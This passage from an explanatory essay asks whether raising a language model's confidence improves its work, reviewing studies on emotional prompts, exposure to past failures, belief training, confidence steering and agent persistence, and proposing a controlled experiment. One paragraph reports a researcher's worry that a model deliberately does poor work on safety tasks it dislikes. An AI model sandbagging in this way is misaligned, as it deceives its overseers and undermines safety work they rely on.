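| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.6% |

Encouragement raised GPT-3.5's rating of its own ability and criticism lowered it, but accuracy rose in both cases. Confidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement. It may have had a small effect, since GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate with encouragement than with criticism.

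Later tests found little benefit. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on difficult tests. Either could greatly change the answer to a single question, but there was no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026), encouragement raised accuracy by about 2.2% when people wrote it and about 0.6% when a language model did. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) also reports mostly small effects from adding the same emotional opening to every question, though matching the emotion to the question gave more consistent gains.

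Users have also tried telling a model that it is an expert. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that this matters less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

A model's output might also depend on its attitude to a task. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that the company's GPT-6 Astra model deliberately does poor work on safety tasks it doesn't like. If he is right, the poor work results from that dislike rather than from low confidence.

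### Showing a model its past results

Past failures make some models more careful about which tasks they accept. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn about nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

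GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as it gained experience, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. All the models chose fairly sensibly given their estimates, so overconfidence hurt them in the same way it hurt the lawyer in the standard case for accuracy.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 still predicted that it would succeed at more than half of the tasks. It accepted about the right number of contracts because its choices were also risk-averse. Its remaining overconfidence may therefore have offset its risk aversion, and correcting only its estimates could have made it turn down contracts worth taking. Barkan and colleagues didn't test this.

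Past failures can also lower the quality of a model's work, which looks more like the lawyer's problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. This happened with larger models too.

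The likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with another error. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Two other studies point to imitation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on difficult science questions, and more than three-quarters of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Seeing earlier answers also made the models more confident, even when those answers were wrong, whereas the lawyer's losses hurt her performance by making her less confident.

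In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that after six small models saw a command fail, their probability of issuing it again rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the harmful effect. If the failure had discouraged the models, a description of it should have discouraged them too.

A record of failed attempts can harm a model's work without changing its confidence. Removing the failed attempts might help for the same reason, so an improvement wouldn't be evidence that confidence improves performance.

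### Changing a model's opinion of itself

Researchers can avoid the problem of imitation by changing the model's self-assessment more directly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Some versions learned reactions that someone who felt incapable might have, and others learned those of someone who felt capable.

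The researchers then gave three of these models, each with roughly 8 billion or fewer active parameters, multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. The "incapable" versions were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose it. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, they chose it about three to six times as often. They were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop when told that their answer to a mathematics problem was wrong.

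The belief changed whether the model tried but had little or no effect on how well it did. Without the extra option, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, with differences of around 2 points in either direction. This comparison holds effort fixed, because the models wrote nothing and the researchers only measured which of the listed answers each model gave the highest probability.

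However, a model that answers in one step has no later work for an early doubt to spoil. Training may also have affected one model's accuracy. On a separate set of factual questions, versions of Qwen3-8B trained on negative beliefs of any kind scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower than versions trained on positive ones. The other two models showed no clear difference.

Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B while it was running. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered 500 new questions. The model could decline to answer.

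| | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |

The model answered many more questions when it was confident, and it got about half of the additional ones right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the confident model does far better. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, confidence makes little difference to the overall score. The lower accuracy in the last row doesn't mean that confidence made the model worse at any particular question, since the model was also answering harder questions that it would otherwise have skipped.

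### Longer effort or better work

Confidence can also make a model do less. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a similar method to models that reason before they answer. Increasing confidence shortened responses by 8% to 20% and lowered accuracy on harder problems, probably because the models no longer went back over important early steps. Increasing confidence only later in the response restored most of the lost accuracy but shortened the responses less.

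A model that is sure of its answer has little to gain from checking it, so confidence reduces effort, as with the student who expected to pass her exam without studying. But confidence increases effort when the alternative is to give up, as it did for the models that could answer "I don't know".

Agents often stop long tasks too early because they wrongly treat them as finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 leading models on tasks that took about an hour and a half on average, and the average pass rate was 6.4%. Many attempts ran out of time, and agents that ended their own runs had often failed to check their work properly. More confidence would probably make these premature stops more common.

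More persistence doesn't always help. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with different horizons, which affected how long they kept working. On one task, the agent with the longest horizon succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took about 23 steps each time. An agent with half that horizon succeeded in 5 of 8 and took 13 steps. These samples are small, but failed attempts on another task suggest a reason. The agent often had a working program but broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors.

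In these studies, confidence most clearly affects whether a model attempts a task and how long it continues. The evidence does not establish that a more confident model does better work with the same effort.

### An experiment that would test the performance model

Compte and Postlewaite's argument applies to a language model only if greater confidence, with nothing else changed, makes the model more likely to succeed. To test this, researchers would have to change the model's self-assessment while holding its ability and computing budget fixed, and measure how often it succeeds.

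Researchers could start with a large set of programming tasks that a program can grade and that the model solves about half the time. Before each attempt, the model would see ten results from its real history on similar tasks. The researchers would select eight successes and two failures for one randomly chosen group, and two successes and eight failures for the other. Every result would be true, but the selection would make the model's record look better or worse than it is, much as the lawyer's memory made her look better to herself. The researchers would leave out the code so that the model couldn't copy old mistakes.

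Two more groups would see the same records attributed to another model. If these records had the same effect, the model's estimate of its own ability would not be the cause.

The researchers would also need to check that the records changed the model's estimate of its chances of success. They should ask a separate copy for this estimate, because a model that writes down a forecast can then read that forecast while it works.

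To hold effort fixed, the researchers should run every attempt for the same amount of computation. A maximum budget wouldn't be enough, since a confident model might stop well before reaching it. They should grade the work at several points, in case the model finishes early and then breaks something. They could let a second set of agents stop at any point. If confidence helped only the second set, the benefit would come from persistence. If it also helped at equal computation, Compte and Postlewaite's condition would hold for that model on those tasks.

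The experiment would have to be large. If the model responded to its record as strongly as the lawyer did in the running example, the flattering record would raise its success rate by about 7 percentage points. Detecting this with 80% probability would take about 760 attempts per group. If the effect were only as strong as the rough estimate from the Bonn slider experiment, it would take about 6,800 per group. Giving both groups the same tasks would reduce the number of attempts needed, because differences in difficulty would largely cancel out.
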